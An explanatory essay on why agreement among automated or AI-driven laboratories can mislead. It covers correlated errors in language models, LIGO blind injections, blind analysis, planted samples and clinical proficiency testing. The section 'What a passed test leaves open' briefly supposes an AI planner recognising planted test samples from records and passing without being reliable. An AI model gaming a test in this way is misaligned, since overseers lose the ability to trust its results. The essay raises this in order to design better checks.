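| Analysis software | The program counts dead cells as living ones | Analyse the raw images with another program |
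| AI model that plans and interprets | The model never orders the control that would show that the compound itself glows, and takes the glow for success | Ask a person to plan the controls |

Changing one row does not change the others. For example, a portable protocol language lets a second laboratory use a different robot, but any mistake in the protocol file is carried over. Some shared parts are also hard to notice, since two brands of robot may contain the same pump.

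### The ceiling on agreement

A simple example shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that if a claim is true, every laboratory reports it. If it is false, a fault common to the platform misleads all the laboratories with probability s = 0.05. When that fault does not occur, each laboratory still errs on its own with probability e = 0.05. The probability that n laboratories all report the false claim is

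s + (1 − s)eⁿ

The first term covers the common fault, which misleads everyone at once. In the second term, the fault is absent and all n laboratories have to make their own mistakes, so e appears n times. A true claim would produce n positive results for certain, so the results are

1 / (s + (1 − s)eⁿ)

times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, this is the factor by which the results multiply the odds of the claim. For one laboratory it is 1 / 0.0975, or about 10.3.

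Laboratories that share nothing do much better, even if each has the same total error rate of 0.0975.

| Positive results | Factor on the same platform | Factor with nothing shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Two | 19.1 | 105 |
| Three | 20.0 | about 1,080 |
| More | Never above 20 | Grows 10.3 times with each laboratory |

As laboratories join the platform, eⁿ approaches zero but s stays the same, so the factor can never exceed 1/s, which is 20. Adding identical laboratories cannot rule out a fault that would mislead them all. Once one laboratory on the platform has produced a false positive, the next has about a 54% chance of producing one too, compared with about 10% for a laboratory that shares nothing with the first.

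Suppose a surprising claim starts with odds of 1 to 10 of being true. One positive result makes it about as likely as not. Three positive results from laboratories on the same platform raise the probability to 67%, while three from laboratories that share nothing raise it to 99%. If an unrelated laboratory replaces one of the three on the same platform, the results multiply the starting odds by about 196 instead of 20.

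Real laboratories also miss true effects, which lowers all these factors. A bigger problem is that nobody knows s. To estimate it, scientists need to test laboratories on a task with a known answer. Counting how often identical laboratories agree would not work, because they would agree whether they were all correct or all misled.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have run that kind of test. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system accepts the majority answer. Two earlier experiments had treated an answer as correct when both versions gave it, which would have hidden any mistake the versions shared. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, checked whether programmers working separately make mistakes independently.

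Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar signals and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

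Each version was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, including two cases where eight failed. If the versions had failed independently, their individual error rates would imply only about 130 cases with two or more failures.

Many of the common mistakes came from misunderstandings of geometry or arithmetic. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer remembered only one of these possibilities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. About half of the faults occurred in two or more versions. The versions that failed together often came from different universities, so differences in teaching and computers had not prevented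 the overlap.

The programs were short and written mostly by students with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other problems. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that extra versions may add less reliability than the assumption of independence predicts, not that extra versions are useless.

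Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. If the same is true of experiments, two laboratories that share no equipment could still make the same mistake, because the experiment makes that mistake easy to make. One example is trying many thresholds on noisy data, as Weber's critics suspected him of doing.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

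N-version programming stayed largely within safety-critical systems because writing a program several times was expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have begun to experiment with the method again, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). An autonomous laboratory could likewise have several AI models interpret a measurement and take a vote.

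Several studies suggest that the vote would be weaker evidence than it looks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair of models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, and no public information explained why.

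Comparing models' shared mistakes with random choice can overstate how related their errors are, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by estimating how often other models gave the same wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten sets of test questions, pairs still tended to share mistakes more often than chance would explain.

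Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing it, because texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. On a scale where 0 means that two models share no more errors than chance predicts, the pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Choosing models that write differently might therefore roughly halve the shared errors beyond chance. The relationship was weak, though, and it may not hold for errors in interpreting experiments.

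In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose it. A model that checks another's work has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded the rest, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

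Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. Some of the models' correlation may come from events that surprised everyone, since these would push even careful forecasters' errors in the same direction.

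None of these studies tested models on laboratory data. A model that reads an X-ray scan has a measurement to work from, which might keep it from repeating a popular mistake. But a yes-or-no question such as "did the compound work?" has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always agree.

### Linked laboratories that divide the work

The best-known projects that connect autonomous laboratories in several countries divide the work among the laboratories instead of having them replicate one another's experiments. In *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters*, an AI planner in the cloud coordinated five laboratories that made and measured candidate materials for lasers. According to *LAP* (2026), the laboratories were in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka, and the project made more than 1,000 candidates and identified 21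 top performers. The planner gave each task to a laboratory with suitable equipment, according to the review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*.

The same review describes a battery project across five countries in which no single laboratory carried out every step. This makes sensible use of specialised equipment, but laboratories that do different steps have no results to compare, and a mistake by a common planner could affect all of them. In the laser project, the team later made gram quantities of material and confirmed the laser performance in a thin-film device. This is closer to a conceptual replication, though the people who did it had also made the discovery.

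A smaller project came closer to a direct comparison. Bai, Mosbach and colleagues (2024), in *A dynamic knowledge graph approach to distributed self-driving laboratories*, linked a robot in Cambridge to one in Singapore. For three days the robots searched for low-cost, high-yield conditions for a well-known reaction, each using the other's results to choose its next experiment. Before the search, the team confirmed that the robots gave consistent results under two sets of conditions.

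Both sites then had trouble with the same step, in which software identifies chemicals by the positions of peaks on a chart. In Singapore, the instrument failed after about ten hours and a reference peak moved. The software picked the wrong peak and calculated a yield of more than 3,500%, which the system rejected as abnormal. In Cambridge, the product's peak shifted slightly and the software missed it. The system recorded a yield of 0% and used that figure to plan further experiments.

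The Cambridge mistake did not change the final result, but it was the more worrying of the two. An automatic check for absurd values would not catch it, because a yield of 0% is possible, and a small shift of this kind could go unnoticed at any site with the same software. The team concluded that two control conditions may be too few for complicated reactions, and that networks of laboratories need experiments designed to check the laboratories against each other.

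*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends such checks between platforms. It treats agreement as a sign that the second site has followed the workflow, but says that agreement is no substitute for confirming the scientific claim. This is right, because two sites can both carry out a faulty workflow correctly.

### A robot that checked people's claims

Eve's tests of cancer research, which King cites, are a more promising model, because people made the claims and a robot checked them with its own method. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, used software to search 12,260 papers on breast cancer for statements that a drug makes a gene more or less active, and found about 36,000. The researchers chose 74 of medical interest. For each one, Eve treated cells with the drug for 24 hours and measured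 the gene's activity. The procedure was the same for every claim, whatever the original paper had done, and people still did some of the steps.

Two teams used Eve months apart, with closely related protocols. They called 43 claims repeatable, but a claim could qualify if only one team found a statistically significant change, in either direction, in one of the two cell lines. Of the 22 successes they called reproducible or robust, six matched the original paper's direction of change in the same cell line and 16 matched it in a different one. One combination of drug and gene appears in both groups.

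When Eve's result agrees with a paper's, the agreement is fairly independent evidence, because Eve's pipettes, procedure and operators all came from outside the original laboratory. The two teams were much less independent of each other, because they shared the robot, the building, the chemical kits and the reference gene used to correct their measurements. Even so, most of the 43 changes were significant for only one team in one cell line, which suggests that noise was a problem too.

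The count of 22 is also less impressive than it sounds. Each claim had up to four chances to pass, and in about a dozen cases Eve found a significant change in the opposite direction from the paper's. Guessing would get the direction right half the time. The search software had also misread some papers, and Eve found significant changes for two claims that the papers had never made. Roper and colleagues count these as lucky discoveries. They may be, but these results also suggest that a significant change was not very hard to find.

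A mismatch between Eve's result and a paper's does not refute the paper, either. Cells of the same line can change as different laboratories grow them, and some papers measured a protein where Eve measured the activity of its gene.

The low cost makes the approach attractive. Roper and colleagues estimated that robots could test all the remaining statements in five years for about $10 million, or $278 each. A project that replicated cancer studies by hand spent $52,574 per completed paper, although it repeated each paper's main results and corresponded with the original scientists. But if one robot tested the whole literature with one procedure, a fault in that procedure could distort the results for thousands of claims. Using two robots with different methods would cost more but make the results much easier to trust.

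### Identical machines or different ones

Laboratories have good reasons to want the same equipment. Until the four catalyst groups standardised their methods, they could not tell how much of the difference between their results came from the catalyst and how much from the stirring.

The arithmetic shows what they would lose by skipping that step. Suppose three laboratories share nothing, but are so poorly controlled that each reports a false claim 20% of the time and misses a true one 20% of the time. If all three report the claim, they multiply its odds by

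(0.8 / 0.2)³ = 64

That is still more than three times what any number of identical laboratories could achieve in the earlier example. But three laboratories this noisy would all report a true claim only about half the time. If two report it and one does not, the factor drops to 4, and the laboratories may argue at length about who was careless. Identical laboratories would rarely disagree, even when they were all wrong.

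Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, describe the same trade-off among people. Scientists need common methods to understand and trust each other's work, but the more methods, data and colleagues they share, the weaker the evidence their agreement provides. Duede and Evans use the philosopher William Wimsatt's phrase "illusory robustness" for findings that seem to have independent support but do not. They worry that open science can make this worse, because the first good data set or program available to everyone may become the standard and crowd out alternatives.

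That risk is real for shared programs, but it is a weaker objection to sharing raw data, which the A-Lab's critics did not have. Sharing data makes independent analysis possible, as long as people do not all run the same program on it.

Standardising also cannot remove a limit that every laboratory shares. Penn State notes that most laboratory studies of catalysts last only days, while catalysts lose effectiveness over months or years. Four groups with identical reactors could agree and still be wrong about which catalyst would last. Hospital laboratories have a similar problem when an outside scheme grades them only against laboratories that use the same machine.

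The two aims conflict less if laboratories pursue them in order. They can first match their methods closely enough to show that they can get the same result, and then deliberately change the parts most likely to mislead them. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways their backup systems could all fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than trusting chance to make the systems different. For the nerve-cell laboratories, the part to change would be the plates, and for the A-Lab's claims about the order of atoms it would be the powder scan.

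Having a person repeat the experiment by hand also adds a difference. Suppose the person is as unreliable as the noisy laboratories and confirms a false claim 20% of the time. Their positive result would still multiply the odds by 4, while one from a fourth robot on the same platform would raise them by less than 1%. This advantage depends on the person's errors being independent of the robots'. Someone who pipettes by hand but uses the robots' reagents, follows their protocol file and lets the same AI model interpret the result has changed only one thing on the list.

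## Blind injections and blind analysis

Agreement between laboratories won't reveal a fault they share, so they need to be tested on a task whose answer somebody already knows. Gravitational-wave physicists have done this with blind injections, in which a small team puts a false signal into a detector without telling the people who analyse the data. Weber's critics had also sent known pulses through his bar, but everyone knew when to look for them.

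In blind analysis, a related technique, analysts fix their methods before they see the real result. This makes it harder for a team to steer towards the answer it wants, whereas blind injection tests whether the team can find and judge a signal.

### Faking a gravitational wave

LIGO has detectors at Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Each sends laser light down two perpendicular four-kilometre arms with mirrors at the ends. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms by far less than the width of a proton. Virgo, in Italy, works the same way.

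To imitate a wave, a team moves the mirrors. Shawhan (2007), in *Update on Blind Injections*, set out the plan for a secret round that year:

1. Choose the number of signals at random, with an average of about two.
2. Give each signal a position in the sky, and calculate how strongly and when a wave from there would reach each detector.
3. Check that LIGO could detect it but that Virgo and a smaller German detector could not.
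4. Feed the signal to a mirror at the end of one arm.

Only a few people would know the details of the injections. With an average of two injected signals, the chance of none was e⁻², or about 14%, so the analysts could not assume there was anything to find.

Because the mirrors physically move, the test covers the whole path from the detector to the final decision. It can also disturb the experiment. A rehearsal in August 2007 knocked the Livingston detector out of operation, according to the Gravitational Wave Open Science Center's *S5 Burst Hardware Injections*.

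### The Equinox event

On 22 September 2007, LIGO's detectors at both sites picked up a short burst at the same moment. Collins, who also followed a later episode in 2010, watched the physicists argue about the burst for 18 months. Collins (2011) recalls in *Gravity's Ghost* that they knew all along it might be a fake.

A year after the burst, Blackburn's *Follow up of the Equinox Event* (2008) reported no sign of an instrument fault and an unusually good match between the two sites. But the burst looked just like the detectors' ordinary noise, and one Hanford detector had been producing more weak glitches than usual around that time. Blackburn concluded that a claim of detection was not "beyond reasonable doubt".

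Only one of three search programs had picked out the burst. Another rated it too weak, and the third did not search such low frequencies. To see how often noise could produce something similar, the analysts shifted the data from one site in time, much as Weber had delayed one of his records. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) estimates the rate at once in 43 years.

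That made an accident look unlikely, but the physicists had run several programs on different frequencies and combinations of detectors. Together, these amounted to 5.1 years of searching. The chance of at least one such accident was therefore

1 − e^(−5.1/43) ≈ 11%

Weber's critics had suspected him of trying many thresholds without making such an allowance. The collaboration thought the chance was too high to claim the burst as a wave, but did not rule it out.

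The burst turned out to be an injection, and the program that found it had reconstructed its shape accurately. The physicists had declined to announce a signal that was in the data. Their caution was reasonable given a 10% chance of being wrong, but it would also have kept them from announcing a real wave of the same strength.

Another injection in the same round imitated two dense objects merging. The ground at Livingston was shaking at the time, so the analysts' rules for rejecting poor data excluded the signal. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010), the analysts had planned to search the rejected data for strong signals, but they learned that the signal was an injection before doing so. The exercise therefore never tested this part of their procedure.

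### Big Dog

On 16 September 2010, LIGO recorded a signal that swept upwards in frequency, as physicists expect from two black holes or neutron stars spiralling together. Scientists on duty recognised it within minutes and alerted telescopes. They nicknamed it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major.

In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, an insider describes working flat out while knowing that the signal might be fake. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, recalls that some colleagues were tempted to think of a Nobel Prize and others to assume that it was an injection and go to bed. The uncertainty was useful because it gave both groups reason to doubt themselves.

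Estimating how often noise could imitate Big Dog led to a problem much like the experimenter's regress. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) describes how the analysts shifted four months of data by every multiple of five seconds, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation. They found five coincidences at least as strong as Big Dog, or one in 40,000 years. After allowing for the other kinds of event they had searched for, they put the rate at less than one in 7,000 years.

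But all five coincidences paired the Big Dog signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston. If the signal was real, it did not belong in the noise estimate, and without it no coincidences were that strong. If it was noise, removing it would make the event look rarer than it was. The analysts therefore needed to know whether Big Dog was real to calculate how likely it was to be real. Weinstein sees no right answer and recommends calculating the rate both ways. Big Dog looked convincing either way, so the choice did not affect the decision.

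Different programs still gave different results. According to Hayama (2011), a search for bursts of any shape rated the event too weak to count as a detection. The successful search had compared the data with calculated signals from merging objects, so it used more information about the signal's expected shape.

The collaboration wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and a committee rechecked the work. Everyone then voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, six months after the signal, about 400 people gathered in California or joined by video to see the envelope opened, and it showed that Big Dog was an injection.

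According to the envelope, the team had injected a merger between a neutron star and a black hole, but the analysts had concluded that both objects were black holes. The signal was also meant to come from a different part of the sky than the analysts had found. LIGO attributed both discrepancies to the injection software, which used an outdated model of the signal and had a plus or minus sign wrong for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they recovered the right answers, so the exercise had tested the injection team's work as well as their own.

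Big Dog showed that the collaboration could recognise a wave that behaved as general relativity predicts, but not that such waves exist. Weinstein calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" for a first discovery, because if there were no gravitational waves, even the most convincing event would have to be noise.

### Making sure that the 2015 signal was real

When LIGO recorded a strong signal on 14 September 2015, many physicists suspected a blind injection like the Big Dog. The managers said they had not set up a blind injection team, and *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) confirms there were none in that observing run.

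The physicists checked this assurance against the data channel that would have recorded a command to move the mirrors, and the channel was empty. They also considered whether a former employee with a grudge could have faked the signal, but could not work out how anyone would hide the evidence. Fraud was still possible, but a fraudster would have had to fool the people who knew the equipment best.

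The channel later helped identify an old injection. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) ran modern software on LIGO data from 2005 to 2010 and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. The software estimated that noise would produce such a strong candidate less than once in a billion years. The event was not on the official lists of injections, but the same signal appeared in the channel that drives one of the Livingston mirrors. Somebody had injected it, apparently cut it off too early, and left no public record. The original searches could not have found it, because they required signals from two detectors and only Livingston was running.

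### Test signals and learning software

The software that found the forgotten injection learns from the data what noise looks like and uses this to rank candidates. To measure its sensitivity, Fong and colleagues added simulated mergers to the old data and counted how many it recovered. At the level where signals are barely distinguishable from noise, the new software did about as well as the original. At a stricter level, where noise would produce one false alarm in 7,000 years, they estimate that it would detect about 55 times as many mergers. The second comparison depends on a single result from the original software, its detection of Big Dog.

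A picture of the data containing the forgotten injection showed a sudden burst of noise and no visible sign of a merger, so a careful person might have rejected it. Fong and colleagues conclude that this would have been a mistake. But the software also ranked highly two other candidates that looked similar and did not match any injection, and nobody has explained them. The software's success with a known signal is a reason to take such candidates seriously, but it does not show what they are.

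Physicists still move LIGO's mirrors to test newer searches. In the latest observing run, they injected continuous signals like those a spinning neutron star might produce. *Monitoring of Continuous-Wave Hardware Injections in LIGO Interferometers* (2026) describes checking results against these signals as a routine requirement. Search programs often use their own simulated signals, which may be inconsistent with each other, but a signal injected by moving the mirrors is the same for all of them.

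### Hiding the answer from the analysts

Blind analysis addresses people's tendency to look for mistakes when a result surprises them and to stop looking when it agrees with their expectations, as Einstein and de Haas did. In CERN's *The Epistemology of Experiment* (2018), Franklin lists blind analysis among his strategies for trusting an experiment.

One method is to add a secret number to the measurement. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, measures how fast the magnetic axes of muons, heavier relatives of electrons, rotate in a magnetic field. An earlier experiment had disagreed with theory, so physicists had strong hopes about the answer. The measurement depends on a clock that should run at 40 megahertz. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, explain that the clock ran at a secret rate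 somewhere between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz. To recover the true frequency, the analysts needed to know the true clock rate:

true frequency = apparent frequency × (true clock rate / 40 MHz)

The range of possible clock rates was about 400 times as wide as the experiment's final uncertainty, so nobody could guess whether the result agreed with theory. Fermilab physicists outside the collaboration set and monitored the clock.

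Five teams analysed the data, each with its own additional secret offset in its software, so no team could adjust its analysis to match the others. Once they had finished, they switched to a common offset and compared results. According to *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025), the comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses used for the final average. The teams corrected these problems before anyone revealed the clock rate.

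The same collaboration looked for a tiny separation of electric charge within the muon, called an electric dipole moment. For *An improved direct limit on the muon electric dipole moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026), the analysts added a false signal of unknown size to the data. Before removing it, they ran a check that revealed only whether the real result was more than three standard deviations from zero. It was, although theory predicted a value far too small to detect. A review found that a vertical misalignment of the detectors had produced an apparent signal. The team settled the size of the correction while the data were still blind, and the final result was consistent with zero.

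Blinding kept the team from choosing a correction that would give zero, but their expectation of zero still affected where they looked for mistakes. If the misalignment had hidden a real signal instead of creating a false one, the result would have passed the check and they would not have had the same reason to investigate.

A secret offset suits the measurement of a single number. In a search for rare events, analysts may be tempted to adjust their selection rules to keep events they like or remove ones they don't. They can avoid this by keeping the interesting data in a "closed box" until they have fixed the rules. LIGO's analysts, for example, set their rules using time-shifted data and simulated signals.

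Searches for dark matter, the unseen matter that seems to hold galaxies together, also use planted events. The LUX and LZ experiments in South Dakota looked for the faint flashes that a dark-matter particle might cause in a tank of liquid xenon. Physicists added false events, known as salt, to the real ones. Analysts could study every event but did not know which were salt, so if they bent a rule to keep a promising event, they might be keeping a fake. Once they had fixed the rules, they learned which events to remove. The salt mainly protected the analysis from bias, whereas Big Dog tested whether a whole collaboration could make a discovery.

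Fixing rules in advance can also prevent analysts from correcting a mistake. In 2003, a blind LIGO search produced one candidate, which was the noise of a propeller plane. The analysts had no rule for rejecting planes because private planes were not allowed over Hanford, but this pilot had lost their way. Weinstein describes a long "religious war" over whether to remove the event after seeing it. Removing it broke the rules of blind analysis, but keeping it meant treating a plane as a possible gravitational wave.

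### Planting samples in a robot's queue

Autonomous laboratories could use both methods. For example, an outside chemist could test the A-Lab by giving coded samples the same kind of label as the laboratory's own and mixing them into the queue, so that neither its staff nor its software knew which samples were tests. The table shows some possibilities.

| Planted item | Correct report | Fault it could expose |
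|---|---|---|
| Ordinary magnesium nickel oxide, with the metals in random places | A known mixture | Software that assumes the atoms are in order |
| A well-known pure compound | That compound | A badly aligned X-ray instrument or a poor match by the software |
| An empty sample holder, as a blank | Nothing present | Contamination, or software that finds patterns in noise |
| An unreactive powder in place of one ingredient | The recipe failed | Software that reports the product it expected |

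The magnesium nickel oxide would have tested for the most common error Leeman and colleagues found in the 2023 results. The A-Lab's team counts some disordered materials as successes, so the outsider and the laboratory would first have had to agree on what the correct report was. They would have argued about this before publication instead of after.

A few planted samples would prove little. If software misreads a fraction p of such samples, the probability that it gets all n right is

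(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that is wrong 10% of the time would still pass a test of 20 samples without error about 12% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, a laboratory would need 59 correct answers in a row. That would take about three days at the A-Lab's rate of 21 experiments a day, or less if the samples went straight to the X-ray instrument.

A secret offset would also work with robots. In an experiment at J-PARC, a particle accelerator centre in Japan, the program that controls the microwave equipment adds an encrypted offset to the frequency and hides the display. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) explains that neither the person who wrote the program nor the person who holds the password may analyse the data. In a trial, the team revealed the offset of −1,926 hertz about a year after the last measurements.

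Ginkgo could have done something similar when GPT-5 was looking for cheaper protein mixtures. If the software had multiplied every measured yield by the same secret number, the mixtures would have kept the same ranking, so GPT-5 could still have improved them. But nobody would have known whether the best one had beaten the published price until the analysis was complete.

The controls in that project were open, since GPT-5 designed the plates and had the contents of each well. Google's prototype also exposed its myoglobin mistake with open controls. Such controls catch many faults, but they do not test whether a system treats a sample differently when it already has the right answer.

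### What a passed test leaves open

A planted sample tests only the steps after it enters the process. If the chemist puts a finished powder into the X-ray instrument, the test does not check the mixing or the furnace. Swapping an ingredient checks more of the process, but it might still not reveal that the furnace runs 20 degrees too hot. LIGO's injections have a similar limit, since moving a mirror does not reproduce a wave's travel through space.

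The test also covers only the kinds of signal that somebody thought to plant. Software that recognises a hundred known crystals may still misread a new one. Scientists may not agree on what counts as a fair imitation of a faint new effect, as with Weber's pulses.

A system that can recognise the planted samples may pass the test without being reliable. The A-Lab's database records where each sample has been, so a powder that had never been in a furnace would stand out unless the chemist also supplied a believable history. An AI planner might find clues in purchase orders or stock lists. LIGO's analysts could have looked for injections in the channel that controls the mirrors, and the test depended on their not doing so. Blocking software's access to such records would be safer than instructing it to ignore them.

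Planted samples can also mislead an autonomous laboratory after the test. LIGO removed Big Dog from its data, but the A-Lab's software learns from its results. If it treated a planted powder as a genuine ingredient, it might avoid good recipes for weeks. The chemist therefore needs a reliable record of every planted sample, so that the laboratory can remove the false results and anything the software learned from them. Such a record can easily go missing, as the injection of June 2007 shows.

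A blind test needs someone outside the loop who knows the correct answer, and that person can be wrong too. LIGO's injection team did not notice its two software errors until the analysts' results disagreed with the answer in the envelope. A chemist who prepares planted powders should check them with a different instrument, and may need to know how to make them by hand. If the same AI model chose the samples, wrote the expected answers and interpreted the scans, it could make the same mistake at each step and still pass the test.

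## Proficiency testing in clinical laboratories

Machines do most routine blood chemistry, and hardly anyone checks a glucose reading by repeating the measurement by hand. Instead, hospitals have relied for decades on proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends identical samples to many laboratories and grades each one's answers against a target value. This shows how well people can check automated measurements without repeating them.

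### The Pennsylvania surveys

In 1946 the pathologist F. William Sunderman and colleagues surveyed how accurately laboratories across Pennsylvania did some common chemical tests. Sunderman and William Belk published the results in 1947. According to *External proficiency testing exercises* (Doxiadis and Lehmann, 2024), the first two surveys produced 37 satisfactory and 35 unsatisfactory results for hemoglobin, and 60 satisfactory and 43 unsatisfactory results for glucose.

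The College of American Pathologists (CAP) took the idea nationwide. *Seventy-five years of service* reports that by 1949 CAP was mailing samples to 650 laboratories, of which about 500 sent back answers. The samples were simple solutions, such as glucose or calcium in water and cholesterol in chloroform. They tested the chemistry but were very unlike blood. In 1969 a British scheme began sending serum, the liquid part of clotted blood, to about 200 laboratories.

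### The American rules

American laboratories at first took part in proficiency testing voluntarily. Congress then passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), and the testing rules took effect in 1994. By January 2020 they applied to about 36,000 laboratories, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022). Laboratories that do only very simple tests are exempt.

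eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, the government's continuously updated text of the rules, sets out the system in force in August 2026. For routine chemistry, a testing programme must send at least five samples in each of three rounds a year. The laboratory has to treat them like patients' samples:

- The usual staff test them alongside the day's other work, with the usual methods.
- They test each sample as many times as they would a patient's, and no more.
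- They do not discuss the results with another laboratory, or another branch of their own, until the deadline has passed.
- They do not send any part of a sample to another laboratory for analysis.

The person who did the test and the laboratory's director both sign a statement that they handled the samples in the normal way.

The programme can set the target value by averaging all participants' answers, after dropping any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean. It can also use a reference method, a highly accurate procedure for checking other methods. If no reference method is available, it can use the average of a peer group, meaning laboratories with similar instruments, methods or chemicals. A peer group with fewer than ten members is normally too small, so the programme uses the average of all participants instead.

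The programme must also look for agreement, either among at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories with good records on that test, or among at least 80% of all participants. It may leave a sample ungraded only after trying both.

An answer passes if it falls within set limits around the target. The agency tightened many of these limits in a revision that took effect in July 2024, because instruments had improved since 1992. Testing programmes tried out the new limits on real results. The older limits in the table come from the Code of Federal Regulations (2013).

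| Test | Older limit | Limit now |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | ±10% or ±6 mg/dL, whichever is greater | ±8% or ±6 mg/dL, whichever is greater |
| Creatinine, a measure of kidney function | ±15% or ±0.3 mg/dL, whichever is greater | ±10% or ±0.2 mg/dL, whichever is greater |
| Albumin, a blood protein | ±10% | ±8% |
| Alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme | ±30% | ±20% |

Some limits include a fixed amount because a percentage alone can be needlessly strict at low concentrations, as the Department of Health & Human Services (2022) explained to inspectors.

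A laboratory passes a round for a given chemistry test by getting at least four of the five samples (80%) right. For blood groups it needs 100%, since a mistake can kill someone who receives a transfusion. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as "unsuccessful" performance. The first time, the agency may order only training or technical help, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record or it has not shown that it is fixing the problem.

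Laboratories that keep failing can be fined, lose permission to do the test, or lose payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Fines can reach $10,000 a day before inflation adjustments. A suspension lasts at least six months, and the laboratory must pass two consecutive rounds before the agency will consider reinstating it.

A laboratory that cheats on a proficiency test by reporting another laboratory's answers as its own loses its certificate for at least a year, and its owner and operator generally cannot run any certified laboratory during that time. Without the ban on copying answers, two laboratories could submit the same mistake, or one competent laboratory could pass the test for others.

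### A European scheme for transplants

Eurotransplant, which matches donated organs with patients in several European countries, runs a proficiency testing scheme for tissue typing. Tissue typing identifies the HLA proteins on a person's cells, which help determine whether the body will reject a transplant. Doxiadis and Lehmann report that the scheme began by sending laboratories small pieces of donors' spleens at irregular times. The samples were real tissue, and the results showed how laboratories performed in ordinary working hours. The share of reliable results rose from 40% in 1977 to 91% in 1981.

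In the early 1990s the organisers of proficiency testing schemes moved to fixed dates and documented their grading methods. Early reports named the laboratories until privacy rules ended the practice. Testing became compulsory through accreditation, the process by which professional bodies certify laboratories. In the United States, federal rules set the samples, limits and penalties. The international standard for medical laboratories is more flexible about new or unusual tests. If no outside scheme exists, a laboratory can use internal checks, which avoids delaying useful tests but gives weaker assurance.

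### Grading a glucose test

Suppose a laboratory receives five samples. The allowed error is 8% of the target or 6 mg/dL, whichever is larger, so the fixed amount applies to any target below 75 mg/dL. The values here are invented.

| Target (mg/dL) | Accepted range | Laboratory's answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 to 56 | 55 | Right |
| 90 | 82.8 to 97.2 | 97 | Right |
| 126 | 115.9 to 136.1 | 138 | Wrong |
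| 200 | 184 to 216 | 211 | Right |
| 300 | 276 to 324 | 318 | Right |

The score is

(4 / 5) × 100 = 80%

so the laboratory passes. Under the older 10% limit, the answer of 138 would also have been right, and the score would have been 100%.

Yet every answer is too high, by almost 8% on average. A patient whose true fasting glucose was 118 would probably get a result of about 127, just above the diabetes threshold of 126. Doctors usually order a second test to confirm, but the same laboratory would probably make the same error again. The grade depends on the number of wrong answers, not the direction of the errors. A careful director would notice the pattern and recalibrate the machine, though the round would not count as a failure under the rules.

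Five samples also reveal little about random mistakes. A laboratory that gets one sample in ten wrong would pass a round with probability

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 92%

The laboratory would have only about a 2% chance of failing at least two of a year's three rounds. The scheme is much better at detecting laboratories that make large errors than ones that are slightly careless.

### Why peer groups hide errors

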